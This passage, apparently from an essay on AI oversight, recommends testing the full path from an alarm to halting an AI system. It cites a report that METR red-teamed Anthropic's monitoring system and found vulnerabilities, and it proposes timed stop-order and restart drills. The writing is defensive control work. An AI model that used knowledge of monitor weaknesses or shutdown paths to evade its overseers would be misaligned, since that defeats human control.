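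Finally, someone has to test the whole path from the alarm to the machines. The alarm may be weak. Axios reports that the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. To test the stop, the group should send a real stop order to a copy of the system that nobody depends on, and time how long it takes until every computer has halted and every outside service has confirmed that no further actions can get through. The group should then restart the copy using only the keys, people and passwords that would still be available with the system down, because the combination to the safe may be stored on that system.
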